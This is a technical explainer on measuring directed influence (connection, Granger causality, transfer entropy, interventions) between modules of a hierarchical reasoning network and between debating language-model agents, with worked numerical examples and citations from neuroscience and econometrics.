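# Attributing directed influence between components of trained networks and between interacting AI agents

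## Three questions about influence: connection, prediction and effect

When two parts of a system change over time and each may react to the other, people want to know which influences which. Economists have asked this about money and income, and neuroscientists ask it about regions of the brain. The question now arises for AI systems too, because many have several parts that respond to one another, either inside a single network or as separate agents that exchange messages. Someone repairing a faulty system needs to know which part to repair, and someone who sees several agents agree would like to know whether they all worked the problem out or one did and the rest copied it.

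The word "drives" covers three separate questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Two small systems show the difficulty.

### Two modules and two agents

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple calculations, most of them multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, to make the outputs correct. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, so each step's computation depends on the previous step. A module is a named part of a network that keeps and updates its own hidden state. One network can have several modules.

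The network that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* has two, a fast one and a slow one, and it solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Its core fits in two lines:

$$z_L^{i} = f_L(z_L^{i-1},\ z_H^{i-1},\ \tilde{x})$$

$$z_H^{i} = f_H(z_H^{i-1},\ z_L^{i}) \text{ if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T, \text{ otherwise } z_H^{i} = z_H^{i-1}$$

Here $z_L$ is the fast module's hidden state, $z_H$ is the slow module's, $\tilde{x}$ is the puzzle in numerical form, and $i$ is the step number. The fast state changes at every step. With T = 4, for example, the slow state changes only at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. At the end, the network takes its answer from the slow state.

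Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as directing the overall strategy and the fast module as carrying out the search. In their equations, each module's update takes in the other's state, so influence can run both ways. The equations don't determine how much runs in either direction, so they don't establish that the slow module drives the fast one.

An agent is an AI system that acts in turns, reading what others produce and producing messages or actions itself. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three agents, all copies of one language model, debate a large set of questions. Each agent first answers alone. In every later round it receives the question, its own last reply and the replies of the others, and answers again. If one agent answers "yes" and another "no", and a round later both answer "yes", it looks as if the first persuaded the second.

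Perhaps the first agent did influence the second, but the second might have changed its answer after reconsidering the question alone. Batra and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the same agents considered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's replies, and agents changed answers there too. Asking an agent why it changed its answer is little help, because much of the reasoning in the transcript came after the choice it was supposed to explain. In a test on one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the experimenters made agents answer right after reading the others' replies, before they could write any reasoning. Among the cases where an agent went on to change its answer, this forced answer already matched the final one 65.4% of the time, against 22.3% in the control.

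### Records, forecasts and interventions

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as the values of a hidden state at successive steps, the daily temperatures of a town, or one agent's answers round by round. The prediction error is the difference between a forecast of the next value and the actual value. Suppose a forecaster who uses only past temperatures has errors of 2, −1, 1 and −2 degrees on four successive days. The average squared error is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. If the forecaster also uses past air pressure and the errors shrink to 1, −1, 0 and −1, the average falls to 0.75, so past pressure has improved the forecast.

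When the answer is "yes" or "no", there is no numerical distance between the possible answers, so the forecaster gives probabilities. Entropy measures how much uncertainty those probabilities leave, in bits. It is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely answers has 2 bits. If seeing one agent's last message changes the forecast of the other agent's next answer from even odds to 90% "yes" and 10% "no", the entropy drops from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

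Unlike forecasting, an intervention changes the system. It sets, removes or replaces a component's state or output from outside while the rest of the system runs as usual. For example, an experimenter can hold the slow module's state fixed for a whole run, or give an agent a message that its partner never wrote.

### Where the answers come apart

Is there a structural connection from X to Y, meaning a path in the equations, weights or message routes by which X can affect Y? Does X have predictive influence on Y, meaning that X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past gives? Does X have a causal effect on Y, meaning that Y changes when someone sets X to a different value from outside?

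X has predictive influence on Y only if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. High ice-cream sales yesterday go with warm weather today, but a forecaster who already knows yesterday's temperature learns almost nothing from the sales. Granger causality (GC) and transfer entropy (TE), the two standard measures for recorded activity, both quantify this improvement, GC as a reduction in prediction error and TE in bits. Neither measures causal effect, despite GC's name.

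If one part has a causal effect on another, the two must be connected, either directly or through other parts. Every other inference between connection, prediction and effect can fail, and there are everyday examples of each failure.

A falling barometer improves the forecast of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm, and no path leads from the needle to the weather. Air pressure affects both, so it is a common driver, a third factor that affects X and Y and can make one useful for predicting the other even when neither affects the other.

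A house with a very good thermostat is the reverse case. The boiler burns more on cold days and less on mild ones, which keeps the rooms at 20 degrees all winter. Past room temperatures therefore predict future ones perfectly, and the boiler's history adds nothing to the prediction, even though the rooms would go cold if the boiler were turned off.

Suppose a woman sends a colleague a digest of the morning paper, which he never opens because he reads the same paper an hour later. The digest reaches his inbox and predicts what he will talk about at lunch, but he would say the same things even if she filled it with nonsense.

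The effect found by an intervention may not hold under other conditions. For example, a hospital's backup generator is connected to the wards, but disconnecting it changes nothing there while the mains power is on. During a power cut, disconnecting it would turn off the lights.

Laboratory systems also show prediction without direct connection, and connection without effect. A small circuit in the crab's nervous system fires in a fixed rotation, and biologists know its wiring. No synapse runs from its PY neurons to its PD neurons. Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, nevertheless found GC from PY to PD in all four animals they recorded, and attributed this to the circuit's strong rhythm. PY reliably fires before PD, which is enough for prediction. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist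 Understand a Microprocessor?*, found connection without effect. They simulated the chip used in the Apple I and the Atari game console, whose every wire engineers have mapped, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 of them made no difference to whether three video games would start.

Whether the slow or the fast module has more effect depends on the task and on the kind of intervention. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) froze one state or the other during Sudoku runs. Freezing the slow state early on lowered cell accuracy by 9.1%, while freezing the fast state barely lowered it, so the slow module seems to matter more. But when they set a state to zero at every step, the loss was similar for both. In mazes, the half-finished route was mainly in the fast state.

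A follow-up study, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models: Perspectives and Misconceptions* (2025), rebuilt the network with only an enlarged fast module and got similar performance. This is evidence that such a network does not need a slow module, but it does not show what the slow module does in a network that has one, because training may find another way to solve a puzzle when a part is missing from the start.

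### The neuroscientists' names for the three

Neuroscientists drew similar distinctions earlier. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) defines structural, or anatomical, connectivity as the physical links between neurons or regions, functional connectivity as statistical dependence between their activities, and effective connectivity as the directional effects of one on another. Structural connectivity matches the question about connection, and effective connectivity comes close to the question about effect. The question about prediction is harder to match, because ordinary functional connectivity, such as a correlation, has no direction.

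Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, deal with this by dividing functional connectivity into an undirected kind, which covers correlation and related measures, and a directed kind, which relates one region's activity to another's past and includes GC and TE. Sporns instead lists GC and TE among the techniques for finding effective connectivity. Friston and colleagues' classification seems better. TE from X to Y is zero exactly when Y is independent of X's past, given Y's own past. This is a statistical property of the recorded data, and it doesn't establish what would happen if someone changed X, as in the barometer example.

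Effective connectivity corresponds only loosely to causal effect. For Friston and colleagues, effective connectivity always rests on an explicit model of the causal influences, which researchers fit to recordings and compare with rival models. They can do this without intervening on the brain, but the estimate is only as good as the models they compare, whereas in an intervention they make a change and observe the result.

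### Why anyone still works from records

Influence is much easier to study in artificial networks than in brains or economies. Neuroscientists mostly cannot inspect the wiring they study. According to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, the worm *C. elegans* was until recently the only adult organism whose wiring was completely known. Economists cannot rerun 2008 with a different interest rate. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of working with artificial networks: every connection and its weight is visible, researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, removing a unit is trivial, and others can later study exactly the same network. With agents, an experimenter can rerun a conversation with one message changed, but language models usually pick words partly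 at random, so it may take many reruns to tell an effect from chance.

There are still reasons to forecast one part from the record of another, even though this may look like a habit from fields with no better choice.

Reading a network's weights shows which components are connected, and usually all of them are. A recurrent layer of 512 units with a full weight matrix has 262,144 connections, and ordinary training leaves practically none of them at exactly zero. Similarly, every agent in the debates of Batra and colleagues receives every other agent's reply. A diagram of these connections would be correct but would do little to narrow the search for influence.

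Many of those connections may also have no effect on the inputs a system actually receives. Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, applied GC to a simulated network that chooses between two options and whose wiring they knew. GC detected the connections they were looking for on hard choices, where the two inputs differed by less than 4%, but not on easier ones, probably because easy choices barely activate those connections. The missed connections are a failure if the goal is to recover the wiring, but closer to a useful result if the goal is to learn which paths the system uses in normal operation. GC also inferred some false connections in these tests, mainly between units that affect each other only through a third.

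Interventions can also require many runs. Jonas and Kording could remove 3,510 transistors one at a time, but removing every pair would take 6,158,295 runs for each game, whereas a single recording of the whole chip can be used to analyse all of them. Runs of large AI agents cost money, and a run in which an agent has sent mail or placed orders should not be repeated lightly. Interventions also disturb the system being measured. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, Anil Seth studies simulated networks that steer a head and eyes towards a target, and argues for analysing the mechanism intact.

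Outsiders often have only logs. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) offers a method they can use, in which a language model estimates how much one speaker's words improve predictions of what another writes next. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum designed mainly for AI agents, shows the method's limits. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses who replies to whom there, and cautions that public traces are not enough to determine how much of the activity comes from humans prompting the agents. If one person prompts two agents an hour apart, the earlier agent's posts will help predict the later agent's posts, even if the later agent never reads them.

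## Granger causality: influence as better prediction

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one time series influences another if knowing the first improves the prediction of the second, but he offered no practical way to test this on data. *Clive Granger*, a memoir by Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), describes how Wiener's paper led Granger, an economist, to define causality in a way researchers could apply to recorded series.

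Granger causality rests on two premises, which Barnett and Seth (2019) set out in *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems*: a cause comes before its effect, and it contains unique information about that effect. A forecast of y may therefore use x's past values but not its present or future ones, and x's influence is measured only by how much those values improve a forecast that already uses the other available information, including y's own past.

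The original definition compares two forecasts of y. One uses all the information in the universe up to the present, and the other uses all of it except the history of x. If the first has the smaller error variance (the average squared error, when the errors average zero), then x causes y. Because nobody can collect all that information, *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) replaced it with a chosen set of recorded series, and replaced the best possible forecast with the best linear one. The usual name for this version, "Granger causality", omits the qualifications in Granger's own term, "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D".

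### Two forecasts and one number

An autoregressive model forecasts a series as a weighted sum of past values. GC from x to y needs two of them. The restricted model uses only y's past, and the full model adds the past of x:

$$y(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\, y(t-j) + e_r(t)$$

$$y(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j\, y(t-j) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\, x(t-j) + e_f(t)$$

The number p is the lag order, meaning how many past steps the models take in. Least squares chooses the weights a, b and c that make the squared errors $e_r$ and $e_f$ as small as possible. In 1982 the econometrician John Geweke turned the comparison into a measure of strength:

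$$F_{x\to y} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(e_r)}{\operatorname{var}(e_f)}$$

F is zero when x's past doesn't improve the prediction. It cannot be negative on the data used for fitting, because the full model can always match the restricted one by setting every c to zero.

Take a system simple enough to solve by hand. Let x be white noise, a series of unrelated random draws, with variance 1. Let y follow

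$$y(t+1) = 0.5\,y(t) + c\,x(t) + \varepsilon(t+1)$$

where ε is separate white noise, also of variance 1. A forecaster who has only y's past can do no better than 0.5 y(t), because x(t) has not yet left any trace in y. The error is then c x(t) + ε(t+1), with variance c² + 1. A forecaster who also has x's past can subtract c x(t), which leaves ε alone, with variance 1. So F = ln(1 + c²).

| c | Error variance without x | Error variance with x | F |
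|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.61 |

With c = 1, y has a variance of 2.67. Predicting y from its own past reduces the error variance to 2, and adding x's past halves it to 1, so F from x to y is ln 2 = 0.69. F from y to x is zero, because x is white noise and past values don't help predict it.

The example also shows that F tracks the weight c only loosely. Changing c from 1 to −1 leaves F at 0.69, so F does not distinguish positive from negative influence. With c = 1, raising the variance of the noise in y from 1 to 4 lowers F to ln(5/4) = 0.22. F also depends on the forecast horizon. With the original noise, the error variances two steps ahead are 2.5 and 2.25, and F drops to 0.11. Barnett and Seth point out that the size of F depends heavily on how the recording interval compares with the delays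 in the system, and they define versions of F for longer horizons. Comparing F between a slow module and a fast one therefore calls for caution. One module may have the larger F only because its target is less noisy or because the recording interval better suits its delays.

### Whole modules, and third parties

A module's hidden state is a vector, so each forecast has a vector of errors, and something must replace the variance. Geweke used the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the errors fill:

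$$F_{x\to y} = \ln \frac{|\Sigma_r|}{|\Sigma_f|}$$

In *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2018) argue for using the determinant of the error covariance matrix rather than the sum of the components' error variances. A small example supports them. Suppose y has two components with uncorrelated errors, and x's past lowers the error variance of the first from 2 to 1 while the second stays at 1. The determinant falls from 2 to 1, so F is 0.69. The sum falls from 3 to 2, which gives 0.41. If we rescale the second component so that its error variance is 100, the determinant version still gives 0.69, but the sum falls from 102 to 101, which gives 0.01. More generally, the determinant version stays the same under any reversible linear mixing of the units within a module, which is useful for neural networks because the scale of a unit can be an arbitrary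 result of training. For Gaussian data, the determinant version of F is exactly twice the transfer entropy.

When a third component z is on record, its past can go into both models. Write V(y | y, z) for the error variance of the best linear forecast of y from the pasts of y and z. Conditional GC is then

$$F_{x\to y|z} = \ln \frac{V(y\,|\,y,z)}{V(y\,|\,y,z,x)}$$

In a simple chain, x affects z and z affects y, each one step later: z(t) = x(t−1) + noise and y(t) = z(t−1) + noise, where x and both noise terms have variance 1. The past of y doesn't help predict y, so the error variance is 3. Adding two lags of x lowers it to 2, so F from x to y is ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, although x affects y only through z. Adding z's past instead lowers the error variance to 1. Adding x's past as well doesn't lower it further, so F from x to y conditional on z is zero.

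Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, used conditional Granger causality (GC) to interpret recordings from monkeys holding down a lever. In one animal, they found GC from the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals, to an area called 7a. When they conditioned on the neighbouring area 7b, this influence was no longer significant. That agrees with the anatomy, since the only known pathway between the two runs through 7b. GC from the somatosensory cortex to the motor cortex shrank only partly when they conditioned on 7b, so 7b does not account for all of it. Conditioning can only account for recorded signals, so an unrecorded common driver can still make one area appear to influence another when it does not.

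### From hidden states to a test

To measure GC between the slow and fast modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a researcher needs to pool many runs on different puzzles, because a single run can have far too few time points for a regression. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) uses the notation $N_H$ for the number of cycles in a run and $N_L$ for the number of steps in each cycle, so a run with four cycles of four steps gives 16 time points. Ding and colleagues show that pooling can work with very short runs. They simulated a network of five variables, whose connections they had set, 500 times for 10 steps each, and conditional GC recovered the connections.

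Pooling runs assumes that they all come from the same process. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that the two modules contribute differently on different tasks, so a regression on Sudoku and maze runs together would average two different relationships and might describe neither.

Between updates, the slow module's own past predicts it perfectly, so the fast module's past has no error to reduce. A test of the fast module's influence on the slow one should therefore use only the steps at which the slow state updates. At those steps, the slow module reads the fast state from the same step. If the log gives both states the same step number, a regression on past values omits the fast state used in the update. Some of the influence then appears as a correlation between the two modules' errors, which Granger called instantaneous causality and attributed largely to slow recording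 and missing variables. Shifting the fast record by one step fixes this.

A joint model of two modules with 512 units each would need 1,048,576 weights for every lag. Researchers usually reduce this number with principal component analysis, which replaces the units with a few weighted sums along which the states vary most. Ten sums per module bring the count to 400 weights per lag. The direction in which one module's state varies most need not be the direction the other module responds to, so the reduction can discard a real influence. It can also create a false one. Suppose the fast module stores information in a component that the reduction discards, and the slow module has a copy in a component that the reduction keeps. The slow module's past will then improve the forecast of the fast module, but only because the model omits the fast module's own memory.

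The time window matters because the method assumes stationarity. As Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017) define it in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, a stationary series has a constant mean, and the covariance between its values at two moments depends only on the gap between them. A network working towards an answer is unlikely to satisfy this. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that hidden states change most sharply early in a run. On mazes most of the change comes at the first step, on Sudoku it fades over several steps, and on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI there is no single drop. Drifting series can give badly wrong results. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Udny Yule showed in 1926 that a regression of one random walk on another, unrelated one appears significant at the 5% level more than 70% of the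 time. A researcher with thousands of runs can subtract the average trajectory and fit a separate model to each short window, comparing runs at the same stage, but narrow windows leave less data for each fit and less room for long lags.

The lag order p is a compromise too. In the chain above, a model with one lag finds no influence of x on y at all, because x takes two steps to arrive. Too many lags, according to *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026), inflate the number of parameters and add false positives. Most researchers choose p by minimising an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for each weight. *grangersearch* (2026), a paper on a software package for GC, gives the two common ones, the Akaike and the Bayesian:

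$$\mathrm{AIC}(p) = \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{2pK^2}{T} \qquad \mathrm{BIC}(p) = \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{pK^2\ln T}{T}$$

K is the number of variables, T the number of observations and $\hat\Sigma_p$ the covariance of the errors. With 20 variables and 10,000 observations, an extra lag must reduce the first term by 0.08 to be worth adding under AIC and by 0.37 under BIC, so BIC selects shorter models. Ding and colleagues note that with very large datasets AIC often keeps falling as lags are added and never reaches a minimum in the useful range. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) adds that AIC may not converge to the true order even as the number of observations grows. It is sensible to repeat the test at several lag orders, which *grangersearch* automates, and to distrust an arrow that appears at only one of them.

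After fitting both models the researcher tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. For a single target series the F-test uses the ratio

$$\frac{(RSS_r - RSS_f)/m}{RSS_f/(T-2m-1)}$$

where RSS is each model's sum of squared errors and m is the number of lags. (This ratio is a different quantity from $F_{x\to y}$, though the two rise together.) Take c = 0.1 from the table, and suppose the measured error variances are exactly 1.01 and 1. With 100 observations the ratio is about 1, which chance alone would exceed roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 observations it is about 10, which chance would exceed about twice in a thousand. The influence is equally tiny in both cases. A network can supply millions of observations, so almost any nonzero influence will pass the test, and the size of F deserves more attention than the significance.

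The estimated F is biased upward when there is no influence. For vector states, Barnett and Seth give the large-sample result that T times the estimate then follows a chi-squared distribution with $p\,n_x n_y$ degrees of freedom, where T is the number of observations, p is the number of lags, and $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of components. The average of a chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom, which is 200 for two modules with ten components each and two lags. With 1,000 observations, the estimate will therefore average about 0.2 between modules that have no influence on each other, nearly the value that c = 0.5 gives in the worked example.

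The restricted model is another source of error. Barrett and colleagues explain that it generally needs infinitely many lags even when the full model needs few, and that using only finitely many makes F too large. Deriving the restricted model mathematically from the full one avoids this problem and gives less biased and more powerful estimates, but it invalidates the chi-squared test. *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* (Gutknecht and Barnett, 2019) derives the distribution that applies instead, a weighted form of the chi-squared that a gamma distribution approximates well.

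Shuffling avoids much of this theory. Ding and colleagues shuffled the order of the trials separately for each recording site and recomputed GC, repeating this 500 times to see how large it gets by chance. For modules, a researcher would pair the slow states from one puzzle with the fast states from another. This preserves each module's own dynamics but breaks the link between the two modules. It also removes their shared input, so a GC value that exceeds the shuffled ones may reflect both modules processing the same puzzle rather than one influencing the other.

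Testing both directions in eight windows on three tasks requires 48 tests. At the 5% level, two or three of them will be significant on average even if no influence exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.001. It remains valid when tests overlap, as those on neighbouring windows do, but is then stricter than necessary. Ding and colleagues instead took the largest GC value from each shuffle and counted an observed value as significant only if it exceeded 99% of those maxima.

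Most of these tests measure fit on the same data used to set the weights. Hendry and Teräsvirta report that this disappointed Granger, who meant his definition to be tested by forecasting new data. A researcher with a trained network can easily do this by fitting both models on some puzzles and comparing their errors on others. Useless lags then tend to increase the full model's error, so F can be negative.

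### Linearity and noise

Everything so far assumes that a weighted sum can express the influence. Suppose y(t+1) = x(t)² + noise, where x follows a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance 1. Large positive and large negative values of x both raise y, so the best straight line through the data is flat and linear F is zero. A forecaster who squared x first would cut the error variance from 3 to 1, for an F of 1.10. According to Barrett and colleagues, linear regression captures all the dependence when the data are jointly Gaussian. There is no particular reason to expect this of hidden states, and modules with gates or attention multiply their inputs together. A researcher can at least check the errors for remaining patterns, which mean that the model has missed something. Cekic and colleagues consider this check extremely important and often overlooked.

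GC also needs randomness. Granger wrote that the theory is not relevant for series without a random element, and gave the example of two series that rise steadily with time. The last value of either series perfectly predicts the next value of the first, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is also deterministic once the puzzle and starting states are fixed. The errors in a regression on its states come from differences between puzzles that the regression does not capture, from discarded components and from a crude linear approximation. These errors take the place of noise, and F depends on their size.

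### Neural networks as forecasters

When a linear forecast is too crude, a neural network can replace it. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate network for each target series. In a shared network, the hidden layers mix all the sources, so it is hard to find weights that control x's influence on y but not on the other targets. With one network per target, x has no influence on y if every weight from x's past into y's network is zero.

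Ordinary training almost never makes weights exactly zero, so Tank and colleagues added a penalty on the size of each source's group of input weights. Training then removes a source unless it improves the forecast enough to outweigh the penalty. A variant penalizes distant lags more heavily, which also selects the lag order for each pair of series. They built versions with feedforward networks, which read a fixed number of past steps, and with LSTMs, recurrent networks that learn which past information to keep.

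They tested both the feedforward and LSTM versions on simulated systems with known connections, mainly Lorenz-96, a model of climate dynamics in which each variable depends on itself and three others. Their score is the probability that a real connection ranks above an absent one, so guessing gives 50%. In a mildly chaotic setting with 1,000 time steps, the feedforward version scored 99.1% and the LSTM 90.0%. In a more chaotic setting, the feedforward version scored 92.0% and the LSTM 96.25%. Allowing 20 lags instead of 5 hardly changed the score of the version that selects lags automatically (94.3% against 94.5%), but the score with the plain penalty fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. They also used simulated gene activity from the DREAM3 challenge, with 100 genes and 46 runs of 21 time points each, which is similar in shape to recordings of a module over many inputs. On all five DREAM3 datasets,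 the LSTM scored higher than every earlier method in the comparison, including a linear model with a similar penalty.

These scores slightly overstate the method's performance because they come from trying a range of penalty strengths and measuring how well the resulting ranking separates real connections from absent ones. Someone who doesn't know the true connections has to pick one strength, and the choice matters. On linear data with a true lag of three, a strength of 0.01 gave false connections and lags that were too long, while 0.037 gave almost perfect results. The method also provides no significance test.

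Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, return to a single shared network. They argue that because GC is a matter of prediction, a well-regularised network that learns to forecast all the series together should also learn the GC structure, without a penalty to select sources. They regularise with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units. To test whether x influences y, they run the trained network with all the inputs and again with x's past set to zero, then compare the errors on y. They leave dropout on and repeat this many times to get a distribution of errors for each case.

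On simulated sets of 1,000 time steps, they scored 1.00 for a fork (one series driving two others) and 1.00 for a collider (two series driving a third). For a chain they scored 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over three datasets. Three series have only six possible arrows between them, so one misplaced arrow changes the score a lot. They also report that the network learned the structure of a linear system with three lags and of a 20-variable Lorenz system, though the Lorenz result averages just two runs. In brain recordings from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten without, they found fewer connections leading from frontal areas in the patients, but nobody knows the true connections in these recordings.

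Setting x's past to zero differs from fitting a restricted model, which is trained to forecast y without x. A network trained with x may forecast badly when x is set to zero simply because its training included no such input, even if y's own past contained everything needed for the forecast. This would produce an arrow where GC, as Granger defined it, has none. Sultan and Ombao also trained versions with inputs dropped at random, which is the natural remedy, but they conclude that the network can learn the structure without this step. Their measure of confidence, the share of repetitions in which removing x raises the error, reflects only the randomness of dropout, so it does not show whether the same arrow would appear in new data.

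Training one network per unit would take 1,024 networks for two modules of 512 units, so a shared model is appealing. But a flexible forecaster makes the lack of noise in a trained network a bigger problem. The modules' own update rules predict their next states perfectly, so an estimator given the complete states and the input approaches zero error as it gets closer to learning those rules. F then grows without limit if the restricted model still makes errors, and is undefined (zero divided by zero) if it makes none. Compressing the states keeps F finite but makes it depend on the amount of compression.

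## Transfer entropy and influence that only appears jointly

A linear forecast can miss an influence entirely, and a neural network used as a forecaster adds its own errors. Transfer entropy (TE) needs no forecasting model. It measures how much knowing X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's next state when Y's past is already known.

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy (TE) to improve on delayed mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another, and researchers had given it a direction by calculating it between X now and Y one step later. But two series can share information just because they have a common history. Schreiber simulated a row of coupled equations that, at one coupling strength, settled into a pattern repeating every two steps. Anyone who knew one site's state could work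 out its neighbour's next state, so the delayed mutual information was 1 bit, even though the sites no longer exchanged any information. TE was zero because the neighbour's own past was already enough to predict its next state.

In symbols, TE is a conditional mutual information:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(Y_{t+1};\,X_t^{(l)}\mid Y_t^{(k)}) = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t^{(k)}) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t^{(k)},\,X_t^{(l)})$$

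The vertical bar means "given", and k and l are the numbers of past steps of Y and X in the calculation. Conditional TE puts the past of a third component after the bar in every term, which Schreiber suggested for known common drivers. Conditioning also removes false links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) calculates both TE and conditional TE, the latter under another name, for tree-shaped networks with Gaussian noise. TE without conditioning gives many false links in these networks, while conditional TE gives only the real ones.

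### Why TE is half of F for Gaussian data

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved the relation between the two measures in a few lines. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). TE is the difference between two such entropies, one for the errors of the restricted model and one for those of the full model. The constants cancel, which leaves

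$$T_{X\to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(e_r)}{\operatorname{var}(e_f)} = \tfrac{1}{2}F_{X\to Y}$$

The natural logarithm gives TE in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. In the linear example with c = 1 and Gaussian noise, F is 0.69, so TE is 0.35 nats, or exactly 0.5 bit. With c = 2, TE is 1.16 bits. The proof also covers vector states and conditional TE.

For roughly Gaussian data, GC gives the same answer as TE and is easier to use. GC estimates have a known distribution when there is no influence, but Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for TE. They also warned that the simplest way of estimating TE, sorting the states into bins, often fails to converge to the right value. TE is more useful when the influence is not linear. For instance, it is positive when y is the square of x plus noise, a dependence that linear F misses. But TE does not solve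 the problem of deterministic networks. Schreiber notes that when one system determines another exactly, TE grows without limit as the measurements become finer.

### Two coins and a gate

TE can also be zero when the influence is as strong as possible. For example, suppose two fair coins, x and y, are tossed at every step, and a logic gate computes z from them at the next step. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate outputs 1 if exactly one coin shows 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both do.

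| x | y | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The tosses are fresh each time, so z's own past doesn't help predict it. For XOR, z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Learning x alone leaves the odds even, because z equals y if x is 0 and the opposite of y if x is 1. The entropy stays at 1 bit, so TE from x to z is zero, and by symmetry so is TE from y to z. But someone who already knows y can work out z from x, so TE from x to z conditional on y is 1 bit.

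For AND, z is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bit. If x is 0, z must be 0. If x is 1, z equals y and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bit, so TE from x is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bit. By the same reasoning, knowing y leaves 0.5 bit of uncertainty on average, and then learning x removes all of it.

| | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of z | 1 | 0.81 |
| TE from x | 0 | 0.31 |
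| TE from x, conditional on y | 1 | 0.5 |
| TE from x and y taken as one source | 1 | 0.81 |

For an AND gate, the transfer entropies from the two inputs add up to 0.62 bit, 0.19 bit short of the total. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) calculates this shortfall for all 16 two-input gates and counts how often such gates turn up in evolved networks. The shortfall is the whole bit for XOR and its negation, 0.19 bit for the eight gates of the AND and OR type, and zero for the six gates that depend on one input or none.

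The zero TE for XOR depends on both inputs being fair coins. If y is 1 nine times out of ten, TE from x rises to 0.53 bit, while TE from y stays at zero because x is still fair. The gate is the same, but judged by TE, x now appears to be the only input with any influence.

Addition produces a milder form of the same effect. Suppose y is the sum of the previous step's x, w and noise, all independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. If w is not recorded, its contribution counts as noise, and the TE from x to y is 0.29 bit. Conditioning on w raises it to 0.5 bit. A recurrent unit that adds up hundreds of inputs is therefore likely to show a small TE from each.

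### Who gets the credit

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use XOR to argue that TE does not measure information flow from X to Y, which they define as information in Y attributable to X's past alone. TE is too large by this standard in one of their examples and too small in the other. (The Barnett here is Nix Barnett, not the Lionel Barnett of the Gaussian proof.)

In the feedback example, y's next value is the XOR of the current values of x and y. The transfer entropy (TE) from x to y is 1 bit, which is all the information in y's next value. Yet x's past alone gives no information about that value. If we started with x's past and then added y's, y's past would supply the whole bit. The two pasts provide the information jointly, and TE assigns it to x only because its definition conditions on the target's past first.

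The other example is an XOR gate with two separate inputs. TE from each input is zero, so it misses their joint influence. Conditional TE detects this influence but assigns 1 bit to each input, a total of 2 bits for an output that contains only 1. James and colleagues, who do not object to TE as a measure of reduced uncertainty, blame a common misreading of conditioning. People think of it as subtracting the influence of the conditioning variable, but it can also add information available only from the variables together.

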